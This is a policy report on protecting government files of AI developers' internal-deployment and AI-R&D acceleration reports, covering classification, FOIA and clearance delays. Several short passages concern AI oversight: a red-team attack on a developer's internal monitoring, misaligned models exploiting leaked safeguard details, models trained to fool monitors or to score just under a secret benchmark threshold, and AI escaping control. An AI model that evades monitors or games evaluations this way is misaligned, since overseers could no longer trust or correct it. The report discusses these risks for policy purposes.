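# Security Clearances, Secure Facilities and Protected Networks for Government Bodies That Receive Reports on AI Development

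## What the reports contain and how governments protect sensitive information

Governments protect sensitive information by checking the people who may see it, controlling the rooms where they read it, and running computer networks that outsiders cannot reach. In the United States, the main safeguard is the security clearance, an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Governments developed these protections for military plans, weapons and intelligence. They now also have to protect companies' reports on how they use their AI systems internally, particularly how much those systems are speeding up the development of better ones.

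Outsiders find that speed-up hard to see because it happens inside the company. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, so governments need information before it starts. In this report, an acceleration report is a document that gives a public body such information, and a report repository is the system, files and rooms where the public body keeps it. Thieves would often want the same details from these reports that governments would.

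### What an acceleration report may contain

No rule yet fixes what such a report must cover. The nearest thing to a template is a table in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which gives example disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The paper defines an "internally deployed model" as any model that a developer uses on tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. This includes models that customers can also use, though the most revealing cases are those that nobody outside the developer has seen.

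On computing power, for example, Charnock and colleagues want developers to state what share of their internal inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) goes to these models, averaged over the preceding month. A rising share can mean that AI is taking over more of the research. A rival company would gain most from stealing the figure, since it shows how a competitor divides its resources and could reveal a big new training run well before release. A foreign state with its own AI programme would gain in much the same way. Theft of the figure could also harm everyone else, because a competitor that sees the share jump may feel compelled to speed up its own automated research.

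Benchmark scores are mostly less sensitive. The table lists RE-Bench, which sets AI agents research-engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Developers already publish such scores when they release a model, and the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both. But the comparison between the internal model and the public one would be worth stealing, especially if it showed a sudden jump in a field like offensive hacking. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the jump early would know what to prepare against, or what to try to steal next.

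To show how autonomous their models are, developers would state how long the models typically work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A rival could learn from this where in the pipeline AI does useful work, and might pick up a use it had not thought of. A saboteur could learn whether few changes get human review, in which case tampered code or poisoned training data would have a better chance of going undetected.

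The entries on safeguards are probably the most dangerous to leak. Charnock and colleagues ask which monitoring systems watch the models, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors consistently. They separate general training methods, which reveal little, from specific safeguards such as a particular monitoring set-up, whose disclosure could expose a weakness. In their example, David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. An attacker who obtained a list of such vulnerabilities before the company fixed them could use it the same day. According to the paper, misaligned models, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, could also exploit such details. Clearance systems were not designed to deal with AI systems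 as readers, so a government that lets AI tools process its files would have to consider this risk.

The governance entries include roughly how many employees can use the internal models, how senior they are, and which uses the company forbids. Outside reviewers want this information to judge the risk from insiders, but it could also help a foreign intelligence service find an insider to recruit.

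Fist and colleagues cover AI development in more detail. Their list of useful information includes how much of a company's progress comes from pre-training, later training, better algorithms and better data, what data it trains on, and how it divides its computing among these activities. They doubt that most of this needs to be secret. They argue that most or all leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the competitive balance, but they make an exception for specific breakthroughs that non-US companies lack. Charnock and colleagues also favour publishing high-level summaries, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted third parties.

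If both papers are right, the public gets the harmless information, and the confidential file that reaches the government is smaller but consists almost entirely of things worth stealing. A repository also gathers reports from several competitors over several quarters, so a thief could compare the companies in a way that none of them could on its own.

### Which duties already produce such reports

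California's law is the furthest along. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

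An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public. Amendments instead required them to be filed confidentially, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. The final law exempts the summaries from the state's public records act and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". Companies file through an online portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential.

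These summaries only partly count as acceleration reports. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor New York's requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. A developer has to mention the speed of its research only if its own assessment treats that speed as part of a catastrophic risk. California may change this. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, asked officials for recommendations on, among other things, having independent organisations verify the risk assessments that companies file. In response, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals two months later for transparency into automated AI R&D and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor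 without human input. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations. If it does, the files at Cal OES will become much more sensitive.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has been enacted and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Large developers will send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must set up a secure way to receive them. Unlike in California, developers need the department's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule, the department can write its own rules, and developers pay for the office. DWT also warns that both state laws could be prime targets of the Trump administration's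 effort to override state AI regulation. Illinois has since adopted its own oversight law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a model report describe how the developer has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This requirement comes closer to covering acceleration than either state law does. The code also lists the capability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. If it doesn't, the models of most interest could be exempt from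 the reporting requirement.

The United States has less reporting at the federal level. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it demand information from industry, to privately collect details of AI development. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finished it. Fist and colleagues describe two bills pending in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential periodic summaries to the Department of Commerce, much like California's. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, unprompted, shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That is about as close as any legal text has come to requiring an acceleration report. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

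### How classification and clearance work

The US federal government classifies information at three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could cause. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. The system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not easily apply to a private company's report, at least until the government has received it. The United Kingdom uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and the European Union has four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret.

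To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that a specific task requires that specific information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no need to know what is in a file on an AI company's monitoring systems. The need to know ends with the task, even though the clearance lasts for years, and whoever holds the document has to judge whether the reader has a need to know. California's law can apply the need-to-know rule without requiring clearances because nothing in the files it covers is classified.

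Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information that comes from intelligence sources and methods. It is divided into separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and a person needs approval for a compartment in addition to a clearance. SCI is not a level above Top Secret, though people often think it is. A company's report would not be SCI merely because it is sensitive. But if an analyst compared the company's figures with intelligence about a foreign programme to judge whether that programme was catching up, the resulting paper could well be SCI.

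Staff may store and discuss SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited after checking features including its walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Staff must leave their phones outside. Classified computing runs on networks separate from the public internet. The Defense Department's SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret and SCI. Both the sender and the recipient of an emailed Secret document must use terminals on a network approved for Secret material.

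Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a federal category for material that is not classified but that a law or policy still requires officials to protect, such as trade secrets and personal records. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance or SCIF, and the computer systems they use must meet set security standards. Many more people can therefore work with CUI on ordinary office equipment, which also increases the number who could lose it. State agencies such as Cal OES rely on their own confidentiality laws for their own files.

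### Rules, people, rooms and networks

A body that receives acceleration reports needs rules that set how strongly to protect each report and who may read it, people who hold the right clearances and understand the subject, and rooms and networks that meet the required level of protection. None of these can replace another, because each guards against leaks that the others do not.

Without rules on who has a need to know, cleared experts will either all read every report or wait for permission that no one has the authority to give. Without technical staff, even a well-guarded report will go unread, or an official who can't interpret it will discuss it with a friend who can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers share details of internal systems and safety measures with relevant government agencies and with their own cleared staff, so the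 shortage of cleared people who understand AI could affect both companies and governments.

An expert with a Top Secret clearance but no approved room must travel to another agency's to read a report, and will read it less often and less carefully. If there is a room but no approved network, the reports stay on paper. Comparing six quarters of figures from four companies then means copying numbers out by hand, and sooner or later somebody types them into a spreadsheet on an ordinary computer. Good vetting doesn't stop hackers, who copied the background files of clearance applicants from the Office of Personnel Management in a breach discovered in 2015.

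California has made a start on the rules in this list. SB 53 sets a need-to-know limit and tells Cal OES to protect the summaries from unauthorised access. It doesn't specify a clearance level or set standards for the room or the network, so Cal OES must decide what "all necessary precautions" means.

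## Deciding how strongly to protect the reports

California left Cal OES to work out what protecting a company's summaries requires. A federal agency first has to decide whether to classify the reports, an option states don't have. Most later decisions follow from that one, since a classified report needs cleared readers, approved rooms and approved networks. An unclassified report needs none of these, but the agency then has to rely on a patchwork of laws on trade secrets and public records.

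### The test for classifying

The rules come from Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama issued in 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification.

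An official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, a written power that belongs to a named person or post. The information must be owned by the US government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must concern one of eight subjects, which include military plans, intelligence sources and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also judge that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and be able to identify or describe the damage.

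An acceleration report would probably meet the subject and damage requirements for classification. The eight eligible subjects include scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. An official could describe the damage without much trouble. For example, a foreign military programme would learn which research tasks American AI agents now do reliably, and use agents the same way.

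When a developer measures its own research, on its own computers and for its own managers, it produces the information for itself. The government doesn't own that information, so no official can classify it, however sensitive it is. Sending a copy to an agency makes this less clear, because the order covers information under government "control" without defining the word, and an agency lawyer could argue that anything in the agency's files is under its control. Even if that argument won, the company would still have the original, and its employees, who have signed no nondisclosure agreement with the government, could presumably go on discussing it.

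The order also requires officials to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level when they are unsure which applies. Nobody may classify information to hide a mistake, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The order defines national security as national defence or foreign relations, so harm to one developer's business cannot justify classification unless the official can connect it to one of these.

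### How a company's report can become classified

A contract is the simplest way for the government to classify a developer's results. If the Defense Department pays a developer to measure how well its agents automate weapons research, the developer produces the results for the government, and the contract can specify which of them are Secret. The company then needs a facility clearance, a finding that the company itself, not its staff individually, may hold classified information.

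A report can also become classified by quoting classified material. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings into the new document, and needs no classification authority to do so. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, tells a developer how the developer's newest model scored on a classified hacking test. If the developer puts the score in its quarterly report, that paragraph is classified as soon as somebody types it, and doing so on an office laptop is a security violation.

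Officials can classify the government's own analysis of a company's report without restricting the report itself. For example, they can classify a paper that compares a developer's figures with intelligence on a foreign programme, but the developer can still publish those figures.

Items that are harmless separately may be classified together if the combination reveals an association or relationship that meets the test and that no single item shows. This is the easiest way to miss that a report needs protection. For example, one developer's share of computing on internal models reveals little about the industry, but the same figure for four developers over six quarters may show which of them is closest to automating its research, and by how much. An analyst could therefore create a Secret document by sorting a spreadsheet. If the analyst has no authority to classify, the order still requires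 them to protect the table and pass it to an agency that does, which has 30 days, a third of a quarterly reporting cycle, to decide.

Unlike other secrets, nuclear secrets are protected without an official deciding to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. On the government's reading, even a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created restricted data, which is why people call it "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to win a preliminary injunction stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere,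 so no appeals court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The White House order of 2009 leaves restricted data entirely to the act. Congress has passed no similar law for AI, so a developer's discovery about automating research stays outside the classification system until the government pays for it or adds work of its own.

### Protecting reports without classifying them

Most acceleration reports would therefore reach an agency unclassified. Several laws limit what officials may do with them, though none was written for this purpose.

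The rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) forbid sharing it without a lawful government purpose. They bind executive-branch agencies, as well as contractors and other recipients through agreements. The legal basis for labeling a company's report CUI is usually trade-secret law. If someone requests a labeled report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, the agency still needs a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

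The most natural Freedom of Information Act exemption for these reports is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened it in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, by dropping a requirement that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agency can give that assurance in one line on its submission form, and should. But Exemption 4 only allows an agency to withhold a document and doesn't forbid its release.

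The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business figures without legal authority. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Espionage Act, which covers national defence information, carries up to ten years in prison. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover state officials or most of the contractors who work in federal offices, so an agency has to bind those contractors to confidentiality by contract. A company can't sue under the act, but it can ask a court to block a planned release as unlawful.

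A 2002 law created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which protects a narrower group of documents more strongly. Companies can voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and communications networks. Officials may not release it under FOIA or state records laws, and litigants can't use it directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. Acceleration reports would fit the programme badly, because a report required by statute is not voluntary. A figure for research speed is also hardly about infrastructure security, although a chapter on the developer's defences against theft might be. The programme also depends on CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

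California's exemption is simpler because SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests as a class, so Cal OES doesn't have to show that each one contains a trade secret. But neither the exemption nor the law's need-to-know rule would apply to a copy sent to a federal agency. FOIA would apply to that copy, and the agency would probably rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it.

All these laws restrain officials, not intruders, so an unclassified federal repository depends on the computer security standards that come with CUI for protection against hacking.

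### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the federal government chose classification for one kind of AI oversight. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directed several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

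Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, and the White House adviser David Sacks praised the cut because it let companies comply without delaying releases. Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology-policy non-profit Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declines to hand over its model still can't refuse the label, which rests on a test that the company can neither see nor contest.

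The order concerns hacking, so it gives developers no reason to report how fast their research is going. But an agency building a channel for acceleration reports would probably start from it, because it is the federal government's newest arrangement for taking in AI companies' secrets. Such a channel needs the order's insider-risk and cybersecurity conditions. Outsiders can't tell how strict those conditions are, because the order only names them and the document that should spell them out is secret.

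The agencies finished that document on time. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September for the text, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind the arrangement. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

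Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, examines the government's index of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it withheld in full. To withhold the seven-page framework, officials cited national security classification, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access. For these, the government cited classification, the 2015 act and Exemption 4, on the ground that it had drawn the partner names from companies' confidential customer lists. Officials can therefore combine several forms of protection, and a requester has to defeat all of them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

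### What classifying gains and what it costs

The case for classifying the reports is that it makes them harder for foreign intelligence services to steal. A service that wants an unclassified file can attack an agency's ordinary network from abroad, with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. It generally needs an insider or physical access to the equipment to get a Secret file from a separate network, and everyone inside has passed a background investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The concern applies at least as strongly to a repository holding several competitors' research figures.

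How much the extra protection helps depends on where else the information is held. A developer's own figures are also on its servers, in its board papers and on its employees' laptops, and a thief will take whichever copy is easiest to steal. Classifying the agency's copy protects only one of these. But the cross-company table and the comparison with a foreign programme exist only inside the government, so classifying them protects the only copy.

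Classifying the reports would burden the people who need to use them. The agency would have fewer technical experts to hire from, since many have no clearance, and those it did hire would work more slowly. An analyst who notices an odd figure in an unclassified report can email the company's engineer and have an answer by the afternoon. If the figure is Secret, the engineer needs a clearance too, and both need an approved line to talk on. Most state officials would not see the reports. Members of Congress can read classified material because of their office, but their staff need clearances, and most don't have one.

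State officials already have a grievance of this kind. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026), a statement to the court by a California state senator supporting Protect Democracy's suit, explained that legislators were working on a bill to set up independent verification of AI systems. They had to decide whether to follow, supplement or depart from the federal framework, but couldn't because none of them may read it. Becker was supporting one side in the lawsuit, but nobody seems to dispute that the legislators may not read the framework. Declassifying it would not have been enough to make it public, because the government also cited other exemptions. But a federal agency can at least choose to show an unclassified document to a state legislature in confidence.

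Classification also makes mistakes harder to find. Agencies are banned from classifying information to conceal error, but the people best placed to notice a violation are those with access, and they must first challenge their own agency. An outsider can request a declassification review and appeal to an interagency panel, but ISOO reported in August that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. The figures in an acceleration report may be out of date within months, so a correction that arrives years later would be nearly useless.

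Critics of Executive Order 14409 make much the same point about its benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Developers' staff who lack clearances may never learn how their models scored. Hickok also predicted that FOIA requests for the test criteria and results would fail. The one large request so far was for the framework, not the test, but its result suggests Hickok is right.

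Hickok concedes that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to land just below it. These risks justify keeping the test questions secret, and probably the threshold, but not the number of covered models, the terms that companies accept, or the way agencies choose trusted partners.

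The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check on the secret part as well. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluations, the agencies would keep the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they have no stake in a developer's result. The extra step would take time and money, but it would address the worry about uncaught errors without revealing anything to adversaries. An agency holding classified analysis of acceleration reports could use the same kind of reviewer.

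For acceleration reports, then, the better default seems to be to leave the company's own text unclassified and classify only what the government adds. The main reason to change this default would be evidence that developers guard their own copies much better than an agency guards CUI. The unclassified government copy would then be the weak point, and the argument for a contract that brings the whole report into the classified system would be much stronger.

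### Splitting one quarterly report

Imagine a developer that files a report each quarter with a federal agency. The developer and all the figures in the table are invented.

| Subject | Public summary | CUI report | Secret addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Internal models used a larger share of inference than last quarter | The share rose from 22% to 31%, with monthly figures | How the rise compares with an intelligence estimate for a foreign programme |
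| Human review | Experts review some but not all changes to the training pipeline | Experts reviewed 40% of changes; a list of the kinds that nobody reviewed | Nothing |
| Hacking ability | Scores on published tests | Scores on the developer's own unpublished tests | The model's score on the NSA benchmark |
| Monitoring | Testers found weaknesses, and the developer has fixed most of them | How the fixed weaknesses worked | A weakness that government testers found and that is still open |
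| Other developers | Nothing | Nothing | A table ranking four developers by how far they have automated research |

The developer writes the CUI report and a public summary for uncleared readers, but does not have to work on the Secret addendum. The NSA already knows the benchmark score, so the agency can add it without the developer having to enter it on a classified computer. Government employees produced everything else in the addendum, which meets the ownership requirement for classification. An official with classification authority still has to describe the damage that disclosing each entry would cause. Disclosing the foreign comparison, for example, would show the other country how much the United States knows about its programme. If the estimate came from intelligence sources, the entry might also need SCI controls. In that case, the agency should move it to a separate document so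 that those controls don't restrict who can read the rest of the addendum.

The monitoring row has a gap. If the developer's own staff had found the open weakness, the agency would have no clear basis for classifying it, and a description in the CUI report would help an attacker more than anything else in the file. The report should say that the weakness exists and how serious it is, and the developer should keep the description until the weakness is fixed.

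The 2009 White House order supports this kind of split. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified, and if the classified part is small, they should put it in a classified addendum whenever practicable. The official who classifies the information also sets a date or event for declassifying it, and the ten-year default applies only if the official can't name an earlier one. Classification might reasonably lapse after two years for the ranking of developers, and for the open weakness it could lapse once the developer has fixed it and the government testers have confirmed the repair.

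The repository also needs a rule to keep staff from accidentally creating a Secret document by combining CUI reports. Agencies that classify information must write classification guides, which list in advance what staff should classify and at what level. The guide for this repository could require staff to use a Secret network whenever they put figures from more than one developer into the same table. Without such a rule, a conscientious analyst who lacked the necessary clearance would sooner or later produce the ranking in the last row of the addendum in an ordinary spreadsheet.

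## Getting staff cleared and how long it takes

An office that splits its files this way can put a new analyst to work on the company reports within about a month, but nobody may open the Secret addendum without a clearance. In early 2026 the government took an average of 85 days to grant a Secret clearance and 148 days to grant a Top Secret one, excluding the slowest tenth of cases in each category.

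The newest government-wide figures cover April to June 2026, the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. They are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and its companion charts, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Both come from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of vetting across the government. The council publishes start-to-finish times a quarter late, so the last complete quarter for those is January to March.

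### From job description to first day

According to the government's *Trusted Workforce 2.0* page, the depth of the checks depends on how risky and sensitive a position is, so the agency has to rate the position before it vets anybody. Officials enter the duties into an online tool that calculates the rating. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit of the clearance system's data, describes the three tiers that agencies are moving to. The moderate tier includes jobs that need a Secret clearance. The high tier includes jobs that need Top Secret or SCI, and some that involve no classified material but would let a dishonest employee do great harm.

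An analyst who reads company reports and the Secret addendum belongs in the moderate tier. One who compares those reports with intelligence on a foreign programme probably needs the high tier. Rating every post high to be safe adds about two months per hire. Rating a post too low also causes delays, because an analyst who later needs Top Secret has to go through a deeper investigation. The Performance Accountability Council lists requests to upgrade posts among the reasons for the recent growth in the backlog.

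The new hire then gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Agency officials told GAO that the questionnaire usually takes people three to ten days. The agency checks the answers and sends the package to investigators. In about 95% of federal cases, the investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). In April to June 2026, investigators sent back 2.9% of packages because of incomplete forms, missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong level of investigation. Rejected packages took an average of 12.5 days to sort out.

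The agency can make a preliminary determination, which lets the person start work before the full investigation ends. Officials look at the questionnaire, the fingerprint results and the few record checks most likely to turn up a problem. In the latest quarter, this took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate.

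A preliminary determination lets the new analyst start work but does not give access to classified information. The analyst can read the CUI reports, which don't require a clearance. The law would therefore let someone three weeks into vetting read how a developer's monitoring works. An agency that thinks this is too early has to write its own stricter rule.

An interim clearance gives temporary access to classified material while the investigation continues. An interim Secret clearance generally covers ordinary Secret documents but not SCI or nuclear restricted data. Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told a House committee in February that the agency was expanding interim Secret clearances, with automated rules to decide who is eligible (*Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*).

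### Investigation and adjudication

Investigators check police, court, credit and employment records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. In April to June 2026, investigations for high-risk posts averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases and 82 days for all cases, against a goal of 45 days for all cases. Moderate-risk investigations averaged 49 days for the fastest 90% and 57 days for all cases. The new analyst's access doesn't change during the investigation, so the analyst keeps reading CUI reports and leaves the room when colleagues discuss the addendum.

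The two averages differ because Congress decided in 2004 that agencies should report on the fastest 90% of cases, and the Performance Accountability Council began counting every case only this year. An office planning its own hiring should use the figure for all cases, since it can't know which recruits will be in the slowest tenth.

After the investigation, a trained official weighs the file and decides whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency is responsible for 85% of national security clearance decisions. That share is so large because it includes the military and contractors. Most civilian agencies decide their own employees' cases, so the Commerce Department, which runs the federal government's AI testing centre, could probably move the repository's hires to the front of its queue.

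According to the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed refusals for contractors' staff, 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The figure appears in the minutes of a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where contractors and officials discuss industrial security. In a year, that office examined 1,024 statements of reasons for refusing or withdrawing a clearance and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

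But adjudication has become a bottleneck. An official told the same meeting that working through the investigation backlog had moved many files into adjudication, where about 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level cases were waiting. The government-wide figures fit that account. High-risk investigations got 23 days shorter, from 90 days in January to March to 67 in April to June, but the council projects that the whole process got only two days shorter, from 148 to 146. The two series don't cover exactly the same cases, but this rough comparison suggests that much of the time saved in investigation was lost elsewhere.

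| Quarter | First-time cases waiting at DCSA | High-risk investigation (days) | Top Secret, start to finish (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 162,000 | 157 | 220 |
| October–December 2025 | 109,000 | 108 | 205 |
| January–March 2026 | 101,000 | 90 | 148 |
| April–June 2026 | 121,000 | 67 | 146 (projected) |

Both columns of days cover the fastest 90% of cases. The goal for the whole high-risk process is 75 days, and even in the best recent quarter it took about twice that long.

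Employees of private contractors wait longer. This matters for acceleration reports because an agency may hire contractors as analysts, and a developer's engineers need clearances before anyone can discuss the Secret addendum with them. *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported an average of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. A newer ClearanceJobs article gives 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, with 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

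The newer figures appear to date from a committee meeting in September 2026. ClearanceJobs warns against reading them as a slowdown from 227 days, because DCSA now averages all cases instead of the fastest 90%. This difference in counting also explains part of the gap between 243 days for contractors and 148 for the government as a whole. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the contractors' investigations averaged 97 days, compared with 82 for all high-risk cases counted the same way.

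### SCI, polygraphs and checks that never end

Someone usually has to nominate a person for SCI approval and explain why the job requires it, and some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph. The start-to-finish figures cover only the initial paperwork, the investigation and the adjudication, so an SCI nomination can add time they don't count. Contractors complained to NISPPAC that the nomination process had been stuck for over a year. The Defense Department said an Air Force pilot program had cut the time by 60–80%, and its representative promised to argue for extending the program to the other services.

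Once cleared, employees come under continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble. This replaces reinvestigations every several years, and DCSA stopped accepting almost all new requests for those at the end of June 2026. A security officer might therefore learn of a new arrest within days, but then has to find out what happened, which can take a long time.

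A person with an unresolved alert may keep their access. According to ClearanceJobs, some are still working in trusted positions, but an open alert can block them from moving to a new contract or programme. In September, Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors have asked DCSA to publish how long alerts take to resolve. Without that figure, an office can't predict how long it would wait for a recruit who has a Top Secret clearance and an open alert.

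The government calls moving a clearance to a new employer a "transfer of trust". The new organisation accepts the earlier decision if the new job is at the same level or lower. Inside the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War), this took an average of one day in January to March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and up to two days in the following quarter. No comparable figure exists for other departments. GAO found in 2024 that the government lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances, and a shared record system that should make transfers easier was running behind its June 2026 date. An office in Commerce that recruits a cleared analyst from the Air Force might get them in a day or two, but should allow for a longer wait.

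These stages give a new analyst the following access to the divided repository, with times counted from the start of the process. The 24-day and 148-day figures are for a Top Secret post, and the 85-day figure is for a Secret post.

| Stage | Average time | What the analyst may read |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted | – | Public summaries |
| Preliminary determination | 24 days | CUI reports that the job requires |
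| Interim Secret clearance | No published average | Ordinary Secret entries in the addendum |
| Final Secret clearance | 85 days | Any Secret entry that a task requires |
| Final Top Secret clearance | 148 days | Top Secret analysis that a task requires |
| SCI approval | Extra, no government-wide figure | Only the compartments that the approval names |
| Unresolved alert in continuous vetting | No published average | Usually the same as before, unless the agency suspends access |

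### The backlog

How long a new case waits depends largely on how many cases are ahead of it. DCSA's backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to Overbaugh. It fell over the following years, then climbed to just over 290,000 in September 2024. By April 2025 it had fallen to 222,700, as Smith (2025) reported, after a special team found steps in the investigation that the agency could cut. In January 2026 it reached about 98,000, the lowest ever.

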